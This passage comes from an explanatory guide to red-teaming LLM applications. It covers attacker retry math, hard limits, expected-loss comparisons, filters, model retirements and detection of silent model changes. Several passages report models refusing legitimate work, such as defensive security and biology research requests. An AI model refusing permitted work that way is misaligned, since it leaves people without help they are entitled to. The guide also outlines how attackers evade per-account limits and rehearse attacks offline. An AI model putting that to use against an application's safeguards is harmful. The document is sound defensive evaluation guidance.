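With p = 1%, d = 50% and r = 3, an attacker gets about six tries on average and has about a 6% chance of success, compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted tries. The developer can therefore model six tries instead of 100. But someone with ten accounts gets about 60 tries and a 45% chance of success. If new accounts are free and anonymous, suspension barely limits the total number of tries.

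Suspension also affects honest customers. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, a customer who sends 200 messages has an 8% chance of collecting three flags. Letting old flags expire would reduce that risk but give a patient attacker more tries.

Monitoring helps more when someone acts on it quickly. If staff review flagged conversations once a day, the developer should model as many tries as an attacker can send in a day. Logging also shows how many tries users make, though it doesn't stop any. If most people give up after three refusals and the most persistent user made 200 tries, the developer has realistic numbers for both a typical user and a persistent one. Linking accounts that share a payment card helps to count one person's tries together.

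Attackers can also practise elsewhere, by buying access to the same hosted model or downloading an open-weight one, and then send the application only the inputs that worked. Limits on tries therefore protect mainly against attacks that succeed occasionally. They don't help with the weak goal on system B, where attacks succeed at the first try, so the developer has to fix that weakness, for example with a filter or by removing a tool.

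Per-account limits also do little against many users who each try once. Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages a month, one in 1,000 is an attack, and the one-try rate is 1%. On average, one attack a month will succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a given month is 63%. If these users choose their goals independently and at random, the result is the same for systems A and B, so the one-try rate is the right figure to use here.

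## How to choose a model from the results

A developer who has tested several candidates now has an attack success rate for each, with an interval, a correction for the judge's errors and a realistic number of tries. Ranking the candidates by that rate would ignore how bad each failure is. It would also reward a model that gets a low rate by turning away customers with ordinary questions. Instead, the developer can decide in four steps:

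1. Write down hard limits for each harm category, before looking at the results.
2. Remove every system that breaks one.
3. Compare the expected losses of the systems that remain.
4. Work out whether more testing could change the choice.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes much the same order. It separates failures that can be given a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from severe ones that people can only rank, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. It sets a maximum probability for each severe failure, excludes any system that exceeds a maximum, however much money it would save, and compares the rest on value and cost.

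### Hard limits

A hard limit is a rule that disqualifies any system with a certain kind of failure, however much money it would save. Some hard limits come from law or customer contracts, and the provider's terms add others that are easy to overlook.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans sexually explicit content. It requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations in medicine, law, credit and several other areas before anyone relies on them, and the firm must tell the people affected that it used AI. If the model controls machinery, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed and force. OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. An application that lacks the required review breaks these rules even if every attack on it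 fails.

Anthropic's policy also prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection without its prior authorization, so a developer should check that the red-team test itself is allowed.

The firm has to decide which other harms get a hard limit. Abbas and colleagues would by default set one for any harm that falls on people who did not accept the risk, or whose price can only be assumed. A shop can put a price on a mistaken discount, but not on showing a customer's address to a stranger. They add that the operator should not set the limits alone, because it benefits from loose ones. They also say that each limit should hold for every affected group, because an average can hide a much higher failure rate for one of them.

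CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, applies a hard limit. It fails any model that gives one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100 on its safety benchmarks. Of more than 130 models tested, three in five failed. The test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

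### What one success shows, and what none shows

If the limit is a ban, one confirmed successful attack rules out the system as tested. A success is confirmed when a person has read the full response and found that it breaks the written rule. The attack doesn't have to work again. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 20 times in a row in 82% of cases, so failed replays are weak evidence that the problem is gone. The developer may repair the system and resubmit it, but it must then be tested against the whole set of attacks, because a repair can cause failures elsewhere.

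If the limit is a maximum rate of successful attacks, how much one success matters depends on the limit. One success in 100 attempts is strong evidence that a system exceeds a limit of one in 10,000, because a system within that limit would produce a success in at most 1% of tests that size. If the limit is 1%, a system exactly at the limit would produce about one success in 100 attempts. A developer who sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore choose one that the system passes.

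A test in which no attack succeeds is much less informative than one in which some do. Suppose a shop could tolerate one leak of a customer's record in ten years and expects 100 hostile conversations a month. That is 12,000 hostile conversations in ten years, so the true attack success rate must be no higher than about 0.008%. To show this by testing alone, the developer would need about 36,000 attempts without a success. A test of 56 attempts without a success can't rule out five leaks a month. Even the larger test would cover only the kinds of attack it included.

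A small test therefore can't certify a system in a category with a hard limit this strict. The developer has to build the protection into the system in one of these ways:

- **Remove the capability.** If the order-lookup tool accepts only the account of the customer who has signed in, no wording can make the model fetch another customer's order through it.
- **Add an independent check.** Ordinary program code can compare every refund with the shop's rules before any money moves. If 2% of attacks get past the model and the check misses 5% of those, 0.1% succeed. A check that fails on the same attacks as the model leaves the rate at 2%, which is why fixed rules are usually a better second check than another language model.
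- **Require human approval.** A member of staff confirms each action before the application carries it out. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions, so the reviewer needs the original facts as well as the model's summary of them.

The developer still has to test the new protection, but can now examine the code and permissions as well as counting failed attacks.

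### Grading severity in the Scale test

The second and third steps both require the developer to know how serious each success was. Oathout and colleagues describe a method for this in their November 2026 account of Scale's cyber-misuse test. In September, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for gaining the model's cooperation, and each attempt was a single message. A language model judged each response and marked it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

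The leading open-weight model had a violation rate of 44%, while every closed frontier model was under 16% and the best two were under 1%. These are large differences on a large test, and a firm building a coding assistant could reasonably use them to draw up a shortlist. They are little help in choosing a model for a shop assistant that never writes code. Scale does this kind of testing for paying clients, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that firms need to measure the difference.

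Scale's graders score the request and the response separately. They grade the request first, from the prompt alone, because seeing how harmful the response is can change how malicious the prompt looks. They then grade how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code still has to find a target, but one who receives only an explanation has to write the code too.

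The two scores together determine the severity. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders also judge the conversation as a whole, so they score three partial answers that add up to a working tool as if the model had provided the complete tool.

A developer can use the same method with different categories. A shop might grade each test by what the customer asked for (a refund within the rules, outside them, or on someone else's order) and how far the assistant went (explained the policy, promised a refund, or paid it). Promising a refund and paying one may both count as successful attacks, but they cost the shop different amounts.

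### Expected losses and the break-even cost

Suppose that two models, A and B, remain after the second step, and that both cost the same to run. The shop expects 100 hostile and 99,900 ordinary conversations a month. A successful attack wins a refund that the rules exclude. For each model,

expected monthly loss = hostile conversations × attack success rate × cost of a successful attack + ordinary conversations × false refusal rate × cost of a false refusal

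The attack success rate here is the share of hostile conversations that end in a successful attack, including any retries. The shop estimates that each false refusal costs $2, because the customer either writes to the staff instead or gives up.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2% | 8% |
| False refusal rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks a month | 2 | 8 |
| False refusals a month | 2,997 | about 500 |
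| Cost of false refusals | $5,994 | $999 |

Compared with B, A prevents six successful attacks a month but costs $4,995 more in false refusals. A is therefore cheaper only if each successful attack costs more than about $830 ($4,995 ÷ 6). Below that amount, B is cheaper, even though attacks on it succeed four times as often.

The cost of an attack should include harm to customers and third parties. Abbas and colleagues warn that a deployment can otherwise look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate or have no claim to compensation. They also recommend subtracting costs from value instead of dividing value by cost. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, another completes 90% at 10 cents, and each correct answer is worth $1. The first system has the higher ratio of value to cost (20 against 9), but the second produces more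 net value per request (80 cents against 19).

*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) reports results for two real models much like A and B. In weekly tests in April and May 2026, attacks succeeded 3.79% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.28% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Flash refused 16.33% of benign prompts and Sonnet refused 1.00%. With the shop's traffic and $2 per false refusal, Flash would be cheaper only if a successful attack cost more than about $20,600. The two models' averages cover different weeks, but this makes little difference, because attacks on Sonnet succeeded 5.21% of the time in the six weeks when Naik tested both models.

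The false refusal rates need more caution. Each weekly run had only 100 benign prompts, and they came from a safety benchmark, not from customers. One of the two judges was a Claude model, which may have favoured Anthropic's models. The study is also the self-published work of one person.

### Measuring false refusals

A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Five of the models show how widely the two rates can vary:

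| Model | Refused benign prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures, so a developer who trusted these rates could drop Llama without deciding how much each measure matters. Choosing between Qwen and Falcon requires weighing one measure against the other. These are small, older models, and the prompts were mostly plain requests without attack techniques, so the rates themselves don't carry over to a current system.

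Newer models can also refuse a lot of legitimate work. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology test, three models refused more than half of the prompts its designers wrote as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not consistently rise with risk.

False refusals are often concentrated in a few tasks. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, another Scale publication, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Overall, 12.2% were refused outright, but the rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems more secure and zero for log analysis. Saying that the work was authorized did not help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

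Some refusals can therefore be very expensive even when the average is $2. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to open-weight models while investigating a break-in because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

To get a refusal rate that fits the loss formula, the developer needs legitimate requests from the application's own traffic, with personal details removed. A random sample will include few of the requests that models tend to refuse, so the developer can sample those separately and weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If 2% of requests touch on a sensitive subject, and the model refuses 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%. On a benchmark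 made up only of sensitive requests, the same model's refusal rate would be 20%.

Oathout and colleagues also write four versions of a request on one topic and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. In the shop, one version could ask how the refund policy works and another for help with a false claim. A model that refuses both has wrongly refused the first.

### When a small test does not settle the choice

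The calculation for models A and B treated their rates as exact. Suppose instead that they come from 100 attacks on each model, with 2 successes for A and 8 for B. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the gap between the rates that runs from just below zero to 13 percentage points. Whether this settles the choice depends on what a successful attack costs:

| Cost of a successful attack | Gap at which the losses are equal | Probability that A is cheaper |
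|---|---|---|
| $400 | 12.5 points | 3% |
| $500 | 10.0 points | 11% |
| $830 | 6.0 points | 47% |
| $2,000 | 2.5 points | 85% |
| $5,000 | 1.0 point | 94% |

The probabilities start from uniform priors and assume that attacks are independent and false refusal rates are known. If an attack costs $400, the test is large enough to justify choosing B, even though it hasn't shown by the usual standard that the models differ. At $830, the two models are about equally likely to be the cheaper one. At $5,000, A is very probably cheaper, and a developer who had to choose today would choose it.

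Uncertainty about the false refusal rates also makes the break-even cost uncertain. If the 3% and 0.5% rates were measured on 1,000 legitimate requests per model, the gap between them could plausibly be from 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The break-even cost would then be between about $460 and $1,260, even if we knew the attack success rates exactly. With 200 requests per model, we could not rule out equal false refusal rates.

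More testing is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. Suppose a successful attack costs $1,000. The developer would choose A on the current results, which give it roughly a 60% chance of being the cheaper model. Knowing the true attack success rates would save roughly $900 a month on average, because in some cases the developer would switch to B. No further test of those rates can be worth more than that. If a successful attack cost $100, B would be cheaper under almost any rates compatible with the data, and more testing would be worth almost nothing for this choice.

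The choices that take the most testing to settle are often the least important. If each successful attack costs $1,000, the developer needs to know whether the gap between the two models' attack success rates is more than 5 points. If the true rates are 2% and 8%, a test would need about 7,300 attacks per model to have an 80% chance of showing that. At $5,000, the gap only has to be more than 1 point, and the test would need about 290. The first test is larger because the two models' losses are nearly equal at $1,000, which also means that choosing the wrong model costs little. The developer can then pick either one, or look for a change that improves both.

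### Filters and permissions as alternatives

Adding a filter may reduce losses more than changing the model. Suppose a filter stops three quarters of the attacks that would succeed on B and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. B's attack success rate falls from 8% to 2%, the same as A's, and its false refusal rate rises to about 1%, a third of A's. Each month, the filter adds about $990 in false refusal costs and prevents six successful attacks, so it reduces total losses if a successful attack costs more than about $170.

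These figures are invented. Published results show why the developer has to measure the filter's effect in the application itself. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack method tested, but the filters still blocked some benign requests. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested agents that use outside tools and found that adding a filter reduced attack success only modestly on GPT-4o and increased it on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

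Some false refusals come from a filter rather than the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured how often commercial models refuse and logged blocks by the providers' filters separately, noting that nothing said in the conversation can change them. A developer who blames the model for these blocks will try to fix the wrong part. If the provider runs the filter, the developer may not be able to adjust it, though Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards for some cybersecurity and life-science work.

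*SoK* (2025), a review of filters for language models, found that filters that read both the user's message and the model's reply raised markedly fewer false alarms than those that read only the message. Seeing the reply helps when a message sounds alarming but the reply is harmless. However, the system has to generate the reply before the filter can judge it.

False alarms also add up across filters. If seven filters each independently block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block 6.8%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots with seven layers of defence, estimates a rate of 7.8% for its own layers and calls that unacceptable for a public service. To bring the rate below 3%, it proposes that an alarm from a single layer raise a risk score instead of blocking the request. The 7.8% and 3% figures are estimates from a model of the system, not measurements.

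Restricting permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack instead of its probability. Suppose an attack costs the shop $1,000 on average. The shop limits the assistant to $50 in refunds per customer and has staff handle the 200 larger refund requests each month, at a cost of $5 per request.

| System | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Model A | $7,994 |
| Model B | $8,999 |
| Model A with the refund cap | $7,094 |
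| Model B with the filter | $3,993 |
| Model B with the refund cap | $2,399 |
| Model B with both | $3,093 |

Switching from B to A saves about $1,000, while keeping B and capping refunds saves $6,600. With the cap in place, the filter costs more in false refusals than it saves on attacks. The filter might still be worth having if attacks could also produce offensive replies, which a refund cap would not prevent.

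### Comparing the available actions

| Action | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The system meets every hard limit, and no affordable change would reduce the loss | Real attacks differ from the tested ones |
| Launch with a filter | The filter prevents more loss than its false alarms cause | It misses the same attacks as the model |
| Narrow the features or permissions | A few actions account for most of the possible damage | Staff have to take over the remaining work |
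| Change the model | Another model does better in the same application | Other behaviour changes as well |
| Test more | A plausible result would change the choice | The test costs more than a better choice would save |
| Do not launch | No available design meets the hard limits, or the expected loss exceeds the application's value | Customers or staff turn to a tool that nobody has tested |

Changing the model is most likely to help when models differ widely on the weakness found. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports Gray Swan results in which prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time on Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model. An assistant that reads strangers' emails would probably gain more from a different model than from another paragraph of instructions. Changing the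 model won't fix a tool that ignores access rights.

Sometimes the developer can combine actions over time, for example by launching without the refund tool and adding it after counting the hostile conversations in the logs. That count replaces a guess in the loss formula.

### The objection that the losses are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody knows what a successful attack costs, and that the number of hostile conversations and the $2 figure are also guesses. Multiplying guesses together can make a weak argument look precise.

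The developer doesn't need exact values, however, only to know which side of the break-even point they fall on. Changing one guess at a time shows how much each of them matters in the choice between A and B:

| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | about $830 |
| A false refusal costs $0.50 | about $210 |
| A false refusal costs $10 | about $4,160 |
| 20 hostile conversations a month | about $4,170 |
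| 500 hostile conversations a month | about $170 |

If everyone at the shop agrees that a successful attack costs at least $10,000, A is cheaper in every row, and they don't need to agree on the cost of a false refusal. If their estimates range from $300 to $3,000, they should first find out how many conversations are hostile and what customers do after a refusal. The application's logs can help with both.

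This reply is limited because changing several guesses at once can move the break-even cost further than any row in the table does. An average can also depend almost entirely on a rare event. If 99 successful attacks in 100 cost nothing and the hundredth costs $100,000, the average is $1,000, and a year of logs with no expensive attack would be little evidence for or against that figure. A small firm that could not survive the $100,000 loss should treat avoiding it as a hard requirement, even though the loss has a dollar value.

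Finally, a firm can't use break-even values to decide which harms it may trade for money. Abbas and colleagues say that a favourable score does not make a harm acceptable; it shows only that somebody has written down the assumptions about it. They want firms to publish those assumptions with reasons, so that other people can challenge them.

### The decision record

The developer should write the decision down on one page while the reasons are fresh. The entries on the right continue the invented example, in which the shop chose model B with a refund cap.

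| The record contains | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision, its date and the person responsible | Launch on model B; signed by the head of customer service |
| The exact system | Model snapshot and host, instructions, tools, filters and settings |
| Hard limits, their sources and how the system meets them | No access to another customer's data (privacy law); the lookup tool accepts only the signed-in account |
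| Attack results, with counts and intervals | 8 successes in 100 hostile conversations; 4% to 15% |
| False refusals, with the source of the requests | 5 of 1,000 requests from last month's logs; 0.2% to 1.2% |
| The judge and the human check | Judge's version; a person read all flagged responses and a sample of the others |
| Traffic and loss assumptions | 100 hostile conversations a month; $2 per false refusal; at most $50 per successful attack |
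| Alternatives and break-even values | Model A with the same cap would be cheaper only if an attack cost more than about $830 |
| Known failures that the shop accepts | The assistant sometimes promises a refund that the rules exclude, within the $50 cap |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, tool or filter; a higher refund cap; more than 500 hostile conversations in a month |
| Where to find the evidence | Location of the full log, the attack set and the written definition of a violation |

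## How the model underneath an application changes

The shop's decision record covers one snapshot of model B on one host. The shop decides when to change its own instructions and tools, but the provider can change the model, or the way it runs the model, sometimes without telling anyone. This happens in four ways:

| What the provider does | What the developer notices | Does requesting a fixed snapshot protect the application? |
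|---|---|---|
| Points an alias to a newer snapshot | Often nothing, because the application keeps running | Yes |
| Retires the model | Requests fail from an announced date, or go to another model | Only until that date |
| Changes the servers or the safety filter behind an unchanged name | Usually nothing | No |
| Withdraws access early, or from some customers | Requests fail with little or no warning | No |

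### Aliases and snapshots

Once an alias moves, the application's old test results describe a model it no longer uses. Requesting a snapshot avoids this.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists claude-opus-4-5 as the undated name of the snapshot claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but it lists every model since Opus 4.6 under an undated name only. The developer has to look up whether such a name can later point to a different snapshot. A provider can also retire an undated name along with its snapshot. When OpenAI announced the shutdown of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a developer asked on its forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether the plain gpt-5-mini would keep working. By November 2026, OpenAI had listed both names for shutdown on 11 December.

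Providers can redirect requests to a different model even when the requested name includes a version number. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced that from 3 December 2026 it would send requests for gemini-omni-1.1-flash to version 1.2 and charge version 1.2's prices. After a redirect like this, the application keeps working, but on a model that its developer may never have tested.

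### Notice periods and the retirements of late 2026

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It promises three months for image models and specialized variants, which include its chat-latest models. Models with "preview" in the name can get as little as two weeks' notice. *Deprecations* shows that OpenAI announced the retirement of gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 8 May 2026 and shut it down on 10 August.

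Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives no minimum notice period. It lists the earliest date each model could be shut down, and Google says it will announce the exact date in advance.

| Provider | Models | Notice | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
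| OpenAI | GPT-5, o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Listed by May 2026 | Not before 16 October 2026 |

OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although they appear to fall under the six-month rule, and it gave no reason in its list. GPT-4o mini, which had the 0% rate in Fox's test, retires on the same day. Fox used it through Azure, where the date may differ.

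Different hosts can retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own. Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers of its own API but tells users of cloud platforms not to rely on getting one. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's forum, a user reported that one of Google's lists had no shutdown date for that model and another had 20 October 2026.

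The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who had already tested the first model would have no results for the second.

A replacement may also reject the old settings. Newer Claude models return an error if a request changes the temperature, so a developer who tested an older one at temperature 0 can't repeat the test on its successor with the same setting. Once a model is retired, nobody outside the provider can send it another attack, so the developer has to collect any responses needed for a comparison before then. OpenAI's API can return a shutdown date for each model, so a short program can check for new dates every day.

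### How late developers migrate

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how developers respond to model retirements. Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for commits (saved changes to a program) from 2024 to September 2026 about moving away from retired models. The search found 22,555 commits, of which Kim matched 5,139 to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people read 300 of these and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. The share differed between groups of commits, so Kim weighted the results to account for this.

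Of the migrations away from retired models, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date (95% interval 79% to 84%). Only 9% of these late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones. Projects also didn't improve much with experience. In the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards.

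The data don't fully support Kim's description of the late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. The two readers classed 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists, so about a third of all migrations were late repairs (0.82 × 0.40).

Migrations tended to happen earlier when providers gave longer notice. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave one year's notice for its Assistants API. In Kim's regression, doubling the notice period was associated with 60% to 65% lower odds of migrating late.

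That estimate is less precise than the number of commits makes it look, because all commits about one retirement share the same notice period and are no more independent than rewordings of one attack. Across the 13 retirements with a known notice period, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06. Some retirements also went against the pattern. Before weighting, 97% of migrations from gpt-4-vision-preview were late with six months' notice, compared with 79% of migrations from Claude Sonnet 4 with two months' notice. The Assistants API may be a special case, because leaving it means rewriting code instead of changing a model name, and that encourages planning.

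In 94% of migrations, the developer edited source code, which means the model's name was written into the program rather than in a settings file. The typical change added six lines for applications that only sent prompts, 155 for applications that retrieve documents, like Fox's, and 693 for applications built on fine-tuned models.

Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. Some developers must have tested without saying so, since 11% of the commits added a line of checking or evaluation code. But there is little sign that many developers compared the old and new models before switching.

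In 8% of genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure. For example, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Hidden failures can also invalidate a red-team test, because a judge may mistake the application's apology for a refusal by the model.

The study covers only open-source projects, and a firm with paying customers may react sooner. It also leaves out developers who switched without naming the old model and projects that nobody ever repaired.

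### Faults and filter changes behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its models' replies worse in August and September 2025, although customers were requesting the same models as before:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
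- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in the software that prepares the model for its chips. The model sometimes lost the most probable next word from its options. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

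Anthropic's own evaluations missed these faults, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. A small red-team test could easily have missed them too. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, a test of 56 independent attempts had a 64% chance of including none of them. Users who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it, so a much larger share of their requests was misrouted than the average. The misrouted share also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Anthropic doesn't report whether attacks succeeded more often during these weeks.

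A provider can also change its filter without changing the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists safety policies among the things that providers update without changing the address an application sends requests to.

Evidence that a provider has silently changed a model is often weaker than it looks. Chishti and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a change at the provider. But they used Claude's website and ran each prompt only three to five times, so randomness could explain the failure. They also cite a well-known study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they say this happened without a version change. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of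 LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions.

Changes to an application may cause complaints even when the model underneath stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, caused six weeks of complaints in spring 2026. The model's weights and the API that other developers use did not change.

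### Losing access early

A provider can also cut off a model or service without its usual notice, or for some customers only. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 7 May 2026, it announced limits on its self-serve fine-tuning service and closed it the same day to organizations that had never used it. From 2 July, customers without recent use could no longer train new models. The rest can train them until January 2027.

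Users in a thread on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, report that requests to Gemini 2.5 models failed before the listed shutdown date. These reports are unconfirmed.

A developer who loses access this way has no time to test a replacement, because the application is already down. Developers can protect against this with a second model, preferably from another provider, that has already passed the application's tests. In Kim's study, 16% of the migrations that named a new model added a second provider while keeping the first.

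### Tracking log probabilities

Developers can watch for unannounced changes without the provider's help. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
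2. Repeat this every hour. The values fluctuate even if nothing has changed, partly because the servers process each request together with other customers' requests.
3. Average each token's log probability over a group of earlier replies and over a group of later ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

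The method works with such a trivial input because retraining or compressing a model usually changes nearly all its weights, which slightly changes its response to almost any input.

With hourly tests, a 5% cut-off would produce about one false alarm a day, so the researchers used a stricter rule for real services. They compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next and flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule probably misses small changes that the shuffling test would detect.

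### Tracking border inputs

Many providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, propose a method called B3IT for detecting model changes from the reply text alone. At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token, so the same input normally gets the same first token every time. But for some inputs, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie.

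1. Send many one-token inputs at temperature 0, three times each, and keep those that get more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times to record how often each first token appears.
3. Send each of the five another three times every day. For each input, add up the absolute differences between the new shares and the recorded ones, and divide by two.
4. Average the result over the five inputs. Flag a change if the average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

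If an input used to get two tokens equally often and now always gets the same one, each token's share has moved by 0.5, so the result is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5. But with only three replies, an unchanged input of this kind will get the same token in all three a quarter of the time, so the method uses several inputs and waits several days.

### Costs and detection results

The researchers tested both methods first on small open-weight models and deliberately altered copies of them, then on commercial services. The score in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered copy than for an unaltered one, and guessing would score 50%.

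| | Log-probability tracking | Border-input tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices | $0.14 | about $2.20 |
| Score on altered copies | 91.5% | about 90% |
| Commercial services watched | 189, for over four months | 53, for 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes matched to a provider's announcement | None | 1 |

A test using a set of algebra questions scored 87.8% on the altered copies. Its interval overlaps the one for log-probability tracking, but running it hourly would cost $332 a year, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price.

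Most suspected changes remain unexplained. The researchers asked providers about some of the suspected changes they had found through log probabilities. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Border inputs revealed the one confirmed change. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, had announced that it would redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model.

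Of the 37 changes found through log probabilities, 34 affected open-weight models, so a developer who uses an open-weight model hosted by someone else loses the stability of a downloaded copy. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 services over a combined 6.9 years of observation, but that result is still compatible with about 0.4 detectable changes per service per year.

Neither method works everywhere. One needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned. Border-input tracking needs a visible first token, which some hosts of reasoning models hide. It also needs a temperature near 0, so the published version wouldn't work on the newer Claude models that reject this setting. Its 23-day trial covered only cheap services. Both methods would have had trouble detecting Anthropic's routing fault in its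 early weeks, when only about one test request in 125 would have reached a wrong server.

### What an alarm means for safety

Detecting a change doesn't show whether safety got worse. New chips, a repaired fault, or training that makes the model refuse more or fewer attacks could each trigger an alarm. Both methods send harmless inputs and check a single token, so their results can't distinguish these causes.

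Neither method would raise an alarm if the provider switched off a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, because such a filter lets the letter "x" through. A developer who relies on a host's filter can check it each day by sending a few requests it is known to block and confirming that the usual notice comes back.

Chishti and colleagues argue that a developer also has to decide in advance which changes matter, how much deviation is acceptable and what to do when a change exceeds that limit. For a red-team test, the most useful part of an alarm about such a change is its date, because attempts logged before then may have been made against a system that no longer exists.

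## Whether a newer version resists attacks better

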